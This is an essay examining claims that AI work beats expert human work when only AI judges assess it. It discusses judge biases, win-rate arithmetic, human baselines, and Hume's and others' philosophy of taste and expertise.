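# Claims that AI work surpasses expert human work when only AI judges it

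## What an AI-judged claim of superiority says and assumes

Researchers and companies often compare writing by AI systems with writing by human experts, and they often have another AI system judge which is better. The evaluator is usually a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write prose, answer questions and follow instructions. An AI judge is a language model asked to score a piece of work or choose the better of two. An AI-judged claim is a claim, based only on the verdicts of AI judges, that AI work is better than human work. The work may be a story, a peer review or a medical answer. Many such claims concern taste-laden domains, fields where no proof, test or measurement settles which of two competent pieces of work is better.

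Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, ran a comparison of this kind at Meta. They removed one section, such as the introduction, from each of a set of published computer science papers. A language model read the rest of the paper and wrote a replacement of about the same length. An AI judge then read the paper with both versions and chose the better one. It chose the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models did the writing and the judging. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that the judges fail to recognise good writing. One could also report it as evidence that AI now writes papers better than scientists do, and the percentages alone don't show which reading is correct.

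### How an AI judge reaches a verdict

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the procedure as a function, *y* = *J*(*x*, *C*). Here *x* is the work being judged, *C* is the context that the researchers supply with it (the task, a list of criteria, perhaps a model answer), and *y* is the verdict. The judge *J* works from *x*, *C* and whatever it retains from its training. It cannot look anything up unless the researchers give it tools to do so.

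In their prompt, the instructions and material given to the model, Li and colleagues addressed the judge as an expert reviewer for a leading machine-learning venue. They gave it two candidate sections, labeled A and B, along with the rest of the paper, and asked it to weigh clarity, precision, substance and fit with the paper as a whole. They told it not to assume that either version was the original. The model then reasoned in writing and ended with a single line naming A or B.

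Researchers can also have the judge score each text separately, usually against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with points. Li and colleagues had a language model draw up the rubric too. Given the paper without the missing section, the model produced four to six criteria with weights *w* that summed to 1. A judge marked each candidate from 0 to 10 on every criterion, and a short program computed the weighted mean of these marks *s*, Σ*ws*, then multiplied it by a length factor. This factor gave full credit to any text between 88% and 115% of the target length and fell to zero over a further 20%. With ordinary rubrics of this sort, the model's section outscored the author's every time. Such a perfect record can mislead because a lead of a tenth of a point counts as a win, just as a lead of five points does.

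A fair comparison also hides each work's author from the judge. The evaluation in *PaperClaw* (2026), which presents a system for writing research papers, is typical. An AI judge rated each paper from 1 to 10 for novelty, soundness, experimental rigour and clarity, and then overall, without seeing the name of the system that produced it. Even when the name is hidden, a judge may still respond to the style of machine prose.

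An AI judge's verdict can also depend on which answer it sees first. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had one model answer each question twice, producing two very similar answers, and had several AI judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and an early version of Claude did so in 23.8%. When GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, it called whichever came first more detailed. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, with the order reversed, and to count a win only when the same text wins both times and a tie when the verdict flips.

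The researchers then calculate the win rate, which is the share of paired comparisons in which the judge prefers one side's work. A rate of 50% means parity. How they treat ties can change the rate considerably. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the judge prefers the AI text in both orders 50 times, prefers the human text in both orders 20 times, and changes its verdict with the order in the other 30, which are ties. The AI's win rate is 50% if the researchers keep the ties in the total but don't count them as wins, 65% if they count each tie as half a win, and 71% if they drop the ties.

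### Where the practice came from

Others had tried AI judging before 2023, but in an earlier version of their survey, You and colleagues credit Zheng and colleagues with formalizing it. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a test of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories including writing, role-play, mathematics and the humanities. Six chat models answered the questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people compared the answers in pairs. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed 81% of the time. With ties and flipped verdicts included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

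That result made AI judges look like a cheap substitute for people when developers badly wanted one. Zheng et al. called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". Older automatic measures counted the words that an answer shared with a reference text, which is little use for judging an essay or a conversation. You et al. add that developers now need verdicts continuously, during training and for large public leaderboards, and that a model can quickly apply the same prompt to any number of texts. Developers use the verdicts to compare models, to filter artificial training data and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns to produce outputs that score higher. A judge's errors can therefore affect how the next model behaves.

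The evidence from MT-Bench is narrower than the claims it has since been used to support. Every answer in the test came from a language model, so the study showed that GPT-4 ranks chatbots roughly as people do, but didn't test how it compares a model with a professional. Zheng and colleagues classed their 58 voters as experts, but most were graduate students judging questions from many fields. GPT-4's agreement with people was near 100% when one model was much stronger than the other, but about 70% when the two were close, as a capable model and a capable expert are likely to be.

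### Four things that "surpasses experts" can mean

In its modest sense, the claim is that the AI's work is better than a typical expert's. Suppose everyone accepted a single ranking of peer reviews, and a model's reviews stood at the 85th percentile of those by experts. The model would beat a randomly chosen expert 85% of the time and lose the other 15%, perhaps sometimes by a wide margin.

The claim that AI work is better than the best expert's is therefore separate, and testing it requires a comparison with the strongest human work anyone can find. A high win rate against a mixed sample of human work is not enough to establish that claim. Readers easily confuse the two claims because "beats human experts" can describe either.

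A poll of experts could settle the claim that most experts prefer the AI's work, even if quality had no standard beyond their preferences. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), for example, human annotators preferred an AI system's peer reviews to human-written ones in 85% of comparisons. That figure is a share of comparisons, not of experts. It could come from annotators who each usually preferred the AI's reviews, or from a large group who always did and a small group who never did. When an AI judge replaces the annotators, its verdict is a prediction of what they would prefer, which a poll can test.

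The last sense is that AI work is better in ways experts cannot see. A story might have a structure that only a more capable reader would appreciate. The idea is coherent, because beginners miss a good deal in expert work and experts may likewise miss things in work better than their own. But on this reading, an expert who prefers the human text no longer counts against the claim, and one who prefers the AI text may do so for the wrong reasons. Li and colleagues observe that a reward learned from non-experts' preferences is limited by those people's judgment. Expert judgment may be limited in the same way, so researchers who have checked a judge only against experts don't know how accurate it is on qualities experts cannot see.

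### Work that a computer can check

Some work is too long for any person to read but can still be checked with little room for doubt. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step, however long the proof is. The earlier version of the survey by You and colleagues describes HERMES, a system that applies the same idea to the reasoning of AI models. It translates a mathematical argument into formal terms and passes it to a theorem prover, a program that tests whether the steps follow.

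A program can check a formal proof, so nobody has to find the proof convincing. A mathematician who wants to rely on it needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in question, and to trust the program. The program applies fixed rules of inference and rejects any invalid step, whoever wrote it. It checks only correctness. Whether the proof is elegant or explains why the theorem is true is a matter of taste, and an AI judge's opinion on that would be no better evidence than its opinion of a short story.

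AI judges do worse than real checks even where both are available. Li and colleagues trained a small model on programming tasks that another system had generated and screened. The trained model averaged 34.0 over three benchmarks when the screening ran each candidate solution against tests, and 25.0 when an AI judge compared the solutions with the correct answer instead. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials. It accepted 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution, but a short story has no reference solution in this sense.

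Much professional work combines facts that can be checked with choices that require judgment. A medical answer may include both, since a reader can check a dose against the prescribing information but can't look up what to tell a frightened patient first.

### The argument in numbered premises

An AI-judged claim starts from the observation that an AI judge preferred the machine's work in most comparisons. Concluding that the machine's work is better, in the strongest sense, requires five premises.

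1. The domain has a standard of quality beyond the judge's liking.
2. The human work was a fair sample of expert work.
3. The judge tracks that standard.
4. The judge's errors do not favour machine text.
5. Where humans cannot check, the judge's accuracy carries over.

If premise (1) fails, the conclusion is only about the judge, just as a survey of one critic's favourites is only about that critic. The standard can be as ordinary as the experts' own preferences, which are enough for the claim that most experts prefer the AI's work.

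Premise (2) concerns the expert work used for comparison. A review that a tired academic wrote just before a deadline is expert work, but beating it does not establish much about experts at their best. The choice of expert work can also depend on AI judgments. To find well-written papers for their tests, Li and colleagues had an AI model rate 400 of them and kept the 13 with the highest scores. For a parallel test on fiction, they chose novels by Nobel laureates and early Pulitzer winners, relying on selections that human juries had already made.

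Of the premises, MT-Bench supports only (3), and only for a contest among chatbots. Another problem is that the text may not contain what matters. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a blind test with 26 research ideas. Each pair compared the researchers' own next version of an idea, reconstructed from the abstract of the paper that followed, with a quick rewrite by a model that had tested nothing. A judge that read only the text often could not tell which was which. Such a judge cannot tell whether anyone checked a claim against the literature, so it can reward an idea for hiding earlier work and mark down one that cites it. Giving the judge a search tool did not remove the problem. The earlier version of the survey by You and colleagues makes the general point that, without verification, a judge assesses how correct an answer looks.

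Even if the judge is accurate, the claim of superiority needs premise (4). Suppose the human text is better in 60 of 100 pairs, the AI text is better in the other 40, and the judge is right 80% of the time. If it errs at the same rate in both groups, it misjudges 12 of the 60 and 8 of the 40, and reports 56 wins for the humans. If all 20 errors fall on pairs in which the human text is better, it reports 60 wins for the AI. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but the result reverses. Researchers have found evidence of machine-text preference, in which an AI judge favours machine-written text more than its quality warrants.

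Only some claims need premise (5), that a judge which was accurate on familiar work remains accurate on work unlike anything in the test. The claim that AI reviews are better in ways experts cannot see depends on it, because experts cannot check the judge there. A claim that AI reviews are better than a typical expert's can avoid the premise by staying within the range where experts are able to check the judge.

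### When the source vouches for itself

Someone might defend premise (3) to a sceptic by saying that other AI judges have confirmed the verdicts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an epistemically circular argument as one that defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises from that same source. The philosopher William Alston first used the term in this sense.

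The standard example of a circular test is a man who checks his eyesight by using it. He looks at a table and believes there is a cup on it, then looks again, sees the cup, and marks his eyesight as correct. After a thousand such trials, his eyesight has a perfect track record. An AI judge can earn the same score by preferring text A and then confirming, when asked, that A is better. A judge with terrible taste would do as well on this test as a judge with excellent taste, so passing it is no reason to think a judge's taste is good.

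In practice, the circularity is harder to notice because one model writes the rubric, another picks the human texts, and a third gives the verdict. Adding judges from other companies helps less than it seems to, because the judges have learned from much the same writing. In the public votes that Zheng and colleagues collected, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with GPT-3.5 94% of the time and with Claude 95%, but with human voters only 87%. Individual voters are erratic, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, agreement among AI judges is a poor measure of their agreement with people.

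Philosophers disagree about how bad circularity is. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, described his results as mixed but mostly optimistic. According to *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016), he held that a circular argument can justify a belief but cannot give it some further, desirable standing. *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* takes the stricter view that the premises of such an argument fail to pass their justification on to the conclusion. Neither view implies that the conclusion is false. A witness who vouches for his own honesty may well be honest, and AI stories may well be better than those of novelists. But circularity removes the support for the conclusion, so a reader who was undecided about the judge before hearing it endorse itself should still be undecided afterwards.

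Using a source to check itself can sometimes be informative. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* contrasts two bad cases, trusting a crystal ball's report on itself and believing a witness solely because he says he is reliable, with a better one, in which a listener critically weighs a rich body of testimony. A long statement can contain contradictions or other slips that reveal a liar. Reversing the order of two texts is a similar test, since it uses the judge's own verdicts and can still show that the judge is unreliable, as it did with the early Claude. The test is better at catching a bad judge than at certifying a good one because, as Zheng and colleagues warn, high consistency may not imply high accuracy.

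Alston's reason for leniency mostly does not apply to AI judges. Lammenranta's *Circularity and Stability* summarises Alston as holding that none of our basic sources of belief, such as perception or memory, can be shown to be reliable without relying on that same source at some point. In fiction, peer review and medicine, an AI judge's verdicts can be checked independently, because novelists, reviewers and physicians can read some of the same texts without knowing who wrote them. An AI judge comes close to the position of eyesight only when no expert can assess the work. For the basic sources, Alston appealed to practical rationality, roughly the thought that people have no better option than to go on trusting their senses. Lammenranta argues that even this appeal fails. It would not justify relying on an AI judge anyway, since people can decline to act on the judge's verdicts but cannot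 in the same way decline to use their eyes.

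## What “better” means where quality is a matter of taste

Premise (1), that a domain has a standard of quality beyond the judge's liking, is easy to accept for bridges but harder for poems. Most people say that there is no disputing about taste, but they also think, inconsistently, that someone who ranks a greeting-card verse above Milton has made a mistake. If there is no disputing about taste, an AI judge that prefers a machine's poem cannot be wrong, but its verdict cannot show that the poem is better either.

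In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume accepted that beauty exists only in the mind of the observer, not in things themselves. But he thought human minds were similar enough that certain forms naturally please and others displease. When a form fails to have its usual effect, he argued, the cause is usually some defect in the observer, just as a man with a fever is a poor judge of flavours. His evidence was that Homer had pleased people in Athens and Rome and still pleased people in Paris and London two thousand years later.

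Hume thought few people are fit to judge art, and he gave five marks of those who are. They have delicacy, meaning they notice every ingredient of a work, and they have practice in the particular art. They have compared many works of different kinds and levels of quality. They are free from prejudice, which includes being able to see a work as its intended audience would. They also have good sense, which they need to see how the parts of a work fit together and how well those parts serve its purpose. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges.

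Hume accepted that this standard would leave some disagreements unsettled. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. He also observed that people treat all tastes as equal when two works are close in merit, but not when they are far apart. Claims that rest on AI judges mostly compare competent machine text with competent human text. Premise (1) can therefore hold for fiction as a whole even if neither story in a particular pair is better than the other.

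### The key in the barrel

Hume explained delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

In a story Hume retells from Don Quixote, two men taste iron and leather in a wine, and are proved right when a key on a leather strap is found at the bottom of the barrel. Even people who couldn't taste the difference could see the key. Researchers could test an AI judge in a similar way by planting a flaw in a story, such as a witness who describes a room she has never entered, and checking whether the judge reports it unprompted. A judge that caught flaws most editors missed would have shown fine perception, and people could confirm this without relying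 on the judge's own word.

An AI judge that noticed a witness's impossible description in a novel would not yet have shown good taste. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, points out that the key in Hume's story of the wine tasters proves the presence of leather and iron, but nothing in the story connects those flavours with the quality of the wine. That connection is easy to grant for wine. In the novel, however, the impossible description might be the author's way of showing that the witness is lying.

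On Windsor's reading, Hume fills this gap with rules of art, generalised from works that have pleased people in many countries and centuries. A good critic shows a bad one such a rule, illustrates it with works the bad critic already admires, and applies it to the disputed case. Windsor imagines two visitors to the National Gallery in London arguing about Caravaggio. One points out that a disciple's receding hand in *The Supper at Emmaus* is too large, and the other admits to having missed it. The rule about proportion is only evidence, since it holds for Italian baroque painting but not for cubism. Rules are also scarce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics*, Hume never gave a clear example of one in the essay, and the scholar Timothy Costelloe has extracted three from his remarks on poetry. Most competent sonnets satisfy all three, which are to be plausible,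 to be coherent, and to prefer simplicity to ornament.

A rubric resembles a set of rules of art, and its value in identifying good judges depends on where its rules came from. Hume's critics have long accused him of arguing in a circle, because he seems to define good art as what true judges approve and true judges as those who approve good art. Windsor answers that the test of time picks out good works without any help from true judges. The rules must come from those works before anyone can use them to identify the judges. When a language model writes the rubric that another model applies, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, nothing outside the models has supplied the rules.

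One could test an AI judge without rules by checking whether it prefers works that have lasted to their forgotten rivals. But language models were trained on centuries of praise for Homer and could pass by repeating it. New works avoid this problem, but we would have to wait to see which ones last. Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century, as Windsor notes, and critics did not rediscover him until the early twentieth.

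### Which of the five marks an AI judge could have

Of Hume's marks of a good critic, comparison is the easiest to grant to a language model, which has been trained on more writing than any human critic has read. Practice is less certain, because Hume wanted a critic to read the same work several times. He thought a first reading was hurried and confused, and that some florid writing pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. An AI judge that picks the better of two stories after reading each once could be misled in this way, though researchers could have it reread them.

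Hume counted anything other than the work itself as a source of prejudice. An AI judge has no friends or rivals among the authors, but it is still prejudiced in this sense if it favours whichever text comes first or prefers machine-written text. As for good sense, current models can analyse a plot or an argument very well. Hume thought that a sensible person with experience of an art could nearly always judge its beauty, but he was generalising about people, whose good sense comes with human feelings.

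Windsor argues that Hume's delicacy involves both noticing a quality and feeling pleasure or displeasure at it, and *Delicacy in Hume's Theory of Taste* (2011) likewise distinguishes it from mere delicacy of perception. Planted flaws test only whether a judge notices them, and no agreed test shows whether a language model feels anything. A judge that reliably predicts the feelings of delicate readers seems as useful as one that has those feelings, but someone still has to check its predictions against the responses of human readers.

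Hume thought the verdicts of true judges had authority over ordinary readers because both share what he called the "original structure of the internal fabric", which works better in the judge. A language model does not have that structure. It may have learned human tastes from human writing, but showing this would take more than a joint verdict of many models.

### Why anyone should care what an ideal judge enjoys

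Even if an AI judge had all five marks of Hume's ideal judge, someone who enjoys thrillers more than Proust could accept that ideal judges prefer Proust and still ask why that should matter to him. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson argued in 2002 that this is the real problem for Hume.

According to *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2010), Levinson argues that people have reason to follow ideal critics if doing so will bring them more aesthetic pleasure. These critics fully appreciate the masterpieces, which have pleased very different people over a long time, so their other recommendations should be rewarding too. Jeffrey Wieand replied that people can't change their taste much, and that the critics' verdicts mainly show the rest of us whether our taste is good or bad. The 2010 essay supports Levinson's view and treats the standard of taste as a forecast. The forecast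 is useful to most people if their capacities for enjoyment cluster around one peak, but it becomes less useful as those capacities spread out. If people fall into separate classes, the critics of one class may be no guide for another.

Levinson later worried that ideal critics would all come to like the same things and lose their individual taste. One of his replies was that they could still differ over works of equal value. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, doubts that such choices are enough to give a critic a distinctive personality, and asks why uniqueness should matter aesthetically at all. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, argues that people risk losing their attachments to particular works. His example is Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead, is fairly indifferent to Mozart, and meets an ideal critic who offers him access to all the beauty in the world.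 Oliver hesitates because the works he loves are part of his life, and perfecting his taste might end his attachment to them. Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, argues that appreciation is so bound up with a person's character and history that people are unlikely to know reliably how an ideal version of themselves would respond.

Riggle's argument counts against making the ideal critic's taste everyone's goal, but it leaves open whether the critic ranks works correctly. Levinson's answer is more useful for AI judges because it sets a condition researchers could test. For several months, they could give some readers books chosen by an AI judge and others books chosen by human critics, then later ask both groups which books they were glad to have read. If the AI judge's readers were no better off, its superior taste would give them no reason to follow it.

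### A poem that only machines admire

If every AI judge ranked a new poem above anything by Keats, but every human reader, including critics, found it flat, should anyone accept the AI judges' verdict that it is a great poem?

The philosopher Richard Wollheim held that judgments of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and, except within narrow limits, do not pass from one person to another. He called this the "acquaintance principle" in *Art and Its Objects*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume similarly denied that it makes sense to infer an object's beauty before feeling the sentiment. Ordinary speech fits the principle fairly well. Someone who has only read the reviews can say that a film is supposed to be wonderful, but would sound odd saying it is wonderful.

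Other philosophers think that people can learn about beauty from testimony, as they learn about most things. People often rightly choose films and holidays on a friend's recommendation. Aaron Meskin argued in 2004 that testimony about art deserves suspicion because so much of it is unreliable, which implies that a reliable witness could pass on knowledge. In 2011, Robert Hopkins distinguished two reasons for pessimism. Testimony might be unable to supply aesthetic knowledge, or it might supply knowledge that some further norm forbids people to rely on when they form aesthetic beliefs.

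If Meskin is right, the verdict on the machines' poem lacks support because nobody has shown that the AI judges are reliable, and a good enough check of their reliability could provide that support. On Wollheim's view, no check would be enough for a reader who had felt nothing when reading the poem. On either view, the verdict might be a reason to read the poem again.

Rereading the poem with help might settle the matter. Hume observed that many people have only a faint perception of beauty but can still enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out. If an AI judge explained the poem and readers came to love it, the machines would have detected something before people did, and Levinson's condition would be met. But a skilful explanation can also persuade people to like a bad poem, so a fair test would give other readers an equally skilful explanation of a mediocre poem and compare how long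 each group's enthusiasm lasts. If nobody came to enjoy the poem after years of patient teaching, Hume's theory would allow no sense in which it was beautiful for human beings, though it might be beautiful for machines if they can be pleased.

### How an outsider can choose between experts

Most people who hear a claim based on an AI's judgment are not experts in the field. If novelists prefer the human story and an AI judge prefers the machine's, these non-experts have to decide whom to believe. Hume called the question of how to tell true judges from pretenders "embarrassing", but he thought people could investigate it like any other question of fact. According to the philosophy blog Aesthetics Today (2016), however, there is no real way to tell which living judges belong among the ideal ones.

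Alvin Goldman's "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) examines the general problem of how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. It lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, others' appraisals of the two experts (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

Arguments are weak evidence when one of the experts is an AI judge. A novice who doesn't follow the reasoning can sometimes still see that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't, which Goldman took as an indirect sign of expertise. Language models write fluent answers to objections whether or not the answers are right, so this sign loses much of its value. The reasons a model gives also may not describe what produced its verdict.

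Counting the experts on each side helps only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so counting them adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Much the same is true of a thousand runs of one model, and models from different companies are only partly independent.

An AI judge's credential is usually a benchmark score, which is only as good as the test behind it. A judge's score for ranking chatbots is little evidence that it can rank novelists. An outsider can check for conflicts of interest more easily. A company that sells a writing model and also supplies the judge has an obvious stake in the result, which is a reason for doubt but doesn't show that the judge is wrong.

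Track records are the most promising of the five. Goldman observed that a novice who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether the predicted eclipse takes place. Judgments of taste rarely produce predictions that can be checked this way. But an AI judge can predict, without knowing the votes, which of two unpublished stories a group of editors will prefer, and anyone can count how often it is right.

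### How far experts agree

A record of matching experts means less if the experts would give a different answer tomorrow. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor and winemaker, tested the consistency of 65 to 70 expert judges a year at the California State Fair wine competition from 2005 to 2008 (*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, 2008). Each panel of four judges received a flight of 30 wines that included three samples poured from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the identical wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. Phoenix New Times reports that a judge's scores typically varied by four points in either direction, so one wine could receive an 82 and a 90 from the same person. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

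Peer review has had a similar test. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 26% of them. Each committee accepted about 22.5% of papers, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would disagree on about 35% (2 × 0.225 × 0.775). Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about 57%, compared with 77.5% expected by chance. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with a tenth of all submissions. The committees disagreed on 23%, and about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the process had been run again.

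The committees agreed more often than chance would predict, so they were responding to something in common, which might be quality or fashion. These results therefore don't show that quality is an illusion, but they do show that one expert's preference for a human text over an AI text, or the reverse, is weak evidence of which is better. Averaging many experts' judgments removes much of the random error, which is a practical argument for Hume's *joint* verdict, but it leaves any bias the experts share.

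An AI judge may well be steadier than the people in these experiments, but so would a judge that always preferred the longer story.

### What expert and lay readers look for

Some disagreement about quality follows a pattern. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to explain why some studies find AI fiction better than human fiction and others find it much worse. They combined five collections of stories and synopses, containing 1,471 texts rated by 101 readers. For each text they computed 17 measures, such as sentence length, vocabulary, changes of mood and how predictable the wording was to a language model.

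The researchers first modelled reader *j*'s score for text *i* as a weighted sum, *U*<sub>j</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>) = Σ *w*<sub>jf</sub> *x*<sub>if</sub>, where *x*<sub>if</sub> is the text's value on measure *f* and *w*<sub>jf</sub> is the importance of that measure to the reader. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicted the readers' choices better than a simple linear model, so they trained a forest for each reader and used each measure's contribution to the predictions as its weight. They then used a program to group readers with similar weights, without giving it information about who was an expert.

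The readers fell into two groups. One was mostly lay readers, who gave the most weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. The AI texts they often favoured had longer, more deeply nested sentences and a richer vocabulary, yet scored as easier to read. The other group was mostly critics and professional writers, who gave more weight to variety of theme, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and how feeling shifts through a story. The human stories they preferred were less cheerful on average, varied more in mood, and moved less smoothly from one sentence to the next. Literature students were in both groups.

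The share of comparisons that went to the AI text differed enormously between collections.

| Readers | AI writer | Human writer | AI text preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | A small model, BART-large | Average writers | 58% |
| Literature students | 12 language models | Writing students | 23% |
| Six literary experts | GPT-4 | The novelist Patricio Pron | 13% |
| Critics and professional writers | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* authors | 2% |

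The differences in the last column could come from the judges' expertise or from stronger human competition. The table can't separate the two, because the business students never read Pron and the critics never read the amateurs' synopses. The comparison between the two groups of readers has the same problem, since each collection had its own texts and rating form. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their division between experts and others is approximate and depends on the dataset. The models are also several generations old, so the percentages don't show how well AI writes now. The finding about what readers look for is more likely to last, and it fits other reports that lay readers sometimes prefer AI imitations, even of Shakespeare.

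Marco and colleagues conclude that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. Hume would have concluded instead that the lay readers lacked practice in judging and comparing writing, and that the experts were nearer the truth. The study's data fit both views, because readers would change what they weigh whether they had learned to see more or had merely acquired a different taste. Following the same readers through several years of literary training would help distinguish the two, particularly if the researchers asked whether the readers still enjoyed their old favourites.

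### Three coherent kinds of superhuman quality

Someone who believes that beauty is entirely independent of any response can coherently claim that a text is better in ways no reader could ever enjoy or use. But AI verdicts would be evidence for that claim only if there were some reason to think the judges could detect such beauty, and human responses couldn't provide one because the beauty is supposed to be beyond them. Three other senses of "superhuman quality" are connected to something people can check.

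The first meaning of "better" is finer discrimination. An AI judge could notice more than any human critic, and an AI writer could control details that no human writer can keep in view. Researchers could test the judge by planting flaws, including ones that experts miss until someone points them out. But finer perception need not produce a ranking that suits anyone else. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* discusses women with four types of colour receptor instead of the usual three. They may see clashing colours on a wall that looks even to others, so they would be poor advisers on paint for everyone else despite discriminating better.

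If "better" means wider appeal, an AI novel would be superhuman if more people, or more kinds of people, enjoyed it than had enjoyed any human novel. A poll could establish that, although average ratings can mislead, because a book that everybody mildly likes may score higher than one that half its readers love and the other half can't finish. Immediate popularity is also different from the lasting appeal that impressed Hume.

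For much professional work, the most useful meaning of "better" is that the work serves a stated purpose more effectively. Hume thought that every work has a purpose and is better the more it achieves it. The purpose of eloquence, he said, is to persuade, and that of history is to instruct. If a medical leaflet is meant to get patients to take the right dose, researchers can count how many do. If a peer review is meant to find errors, researchers can plant some and count how many the review catches. An AI could outperform every expert on these measures even if no judge admired its prose. People still have to choose the purpose, and they may disagree, since a leaflet that gets patients to take the right dose can also frighten them. Hume thought the purpose of poetry was to please by means of the passions and the imagination, so the only way to measure its success is to ask readers.

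## What a win rate from AI judges can show

A win rate compares AI work only with the human work that researchers collected. Premise (2) of the argument for an AI-judged claim is that this was a fair sample of expert work. Earlier claims that machines had surpassed people often failed because they lacked such a sample, even when the questions had right answers and no AI judged the responses.

### The human side of the comparison

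*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks. The leading programs had beaten the human score on six of them. On nearly all the tasks, the programs answered the whole test while people answered only a sample, in one case 3% of the questions. For a task on whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the people tested were not lexicographers and were not shown the senses that the task distinguished. The human scores that machines surpassed often came from hurried and badly paid people. Online workers earned an average of $3.60 an hour on a SuperGLUE task that tested reading with common sense, and the instructions for SQuAD, a separate reading test, advised workers to finish five questions in two minutes.

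*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology. Under it, researchers should at least state how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use. For full credit, they must also describe how they motivated participants and how long a typical question took them. Developers work hard to get the best out of a model, and if nobody encourages the human participants to try, their scores will be artificially low.

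A careful human baseline is expensive. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience. They had to pass a video interview, a training course and a quiz, and OpenAI paid them well. They supplied tasks based on their own work, and each task took about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared unlabelled human and AI versions, usually spending over an hour on each comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of cases.

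The tasks and instructions also affected the result. Models won more often on tasks that took a professional less than two hours than on longer ones. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Professionals normally have to find out what the client wants, and a full written brief removes that part of the job.

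Experts whose published work serves as the baseline received no instructions. A scientist who wrote an introduction for conference readers is at a disadvantage against a model whose prompt contains the judge's criteria. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which reuses the GDPval tasks with AI judges, avoids this by withholding the rubric from the AI system that does the work.

An AI judge may also prefer a text because it is longer, so Li and colleagues asked their model for a section about as long as the original. But extra length can be padding or substance. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, adjusted an AI judge's verdicts for length and formatting on pairs in which the worse answer was superficially attractive. In one group of pairs, agreement with human labels rose from 58% to 86%. On a collection of summaries that people had scored, adjusting for length made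 the judge worse at finding the best ones, because people had also preferred longer summaries. Researchers can report the win rate with and without length matching, and a large difference would be worth investigating.

Selecting among drafts can produce a high win rate even when skill is equal. Suppose an AI and an expert write equally well, and the quality of their drafts varies at random. A perfect judge picks the best of four AI drafts and compares it with the expert's only draft. The AI wins 80% of the time, because each of the five drafts is equally likely to be the best and four of them are the AI's. A fair test would enter the AI's first draft or let the expert choose among several too.

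When an AI judge chooses the draft, its choice also reflects its own preferences, so a different judge should decide the contest. Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the best of four GPT-5 submissions, and also gave the model a better prompt and some web access. Together these changes raised its win rate with human graders by about five percentage points. That is far less than the 30 points in the invented example, presumably because one model's drafts are much alike and GPT-5 did not always choose the best one.

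Small samples add uncertainty. If a judge prefers the AI text in 80 of 100 independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, and with 20 pairs it is about 18. Adding judges does not enlarge the sample. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges vote on 100 pairs of answers, which gave 1,000 votes. In one such set, counting every vote as a separate observation gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Counting each pair once gave 1.52. In up to 28% of the sets they tried, the difference was significant only when every vote was counted separately. Similarly, fifty stories by one novelist are weak evidence about novelists in general.

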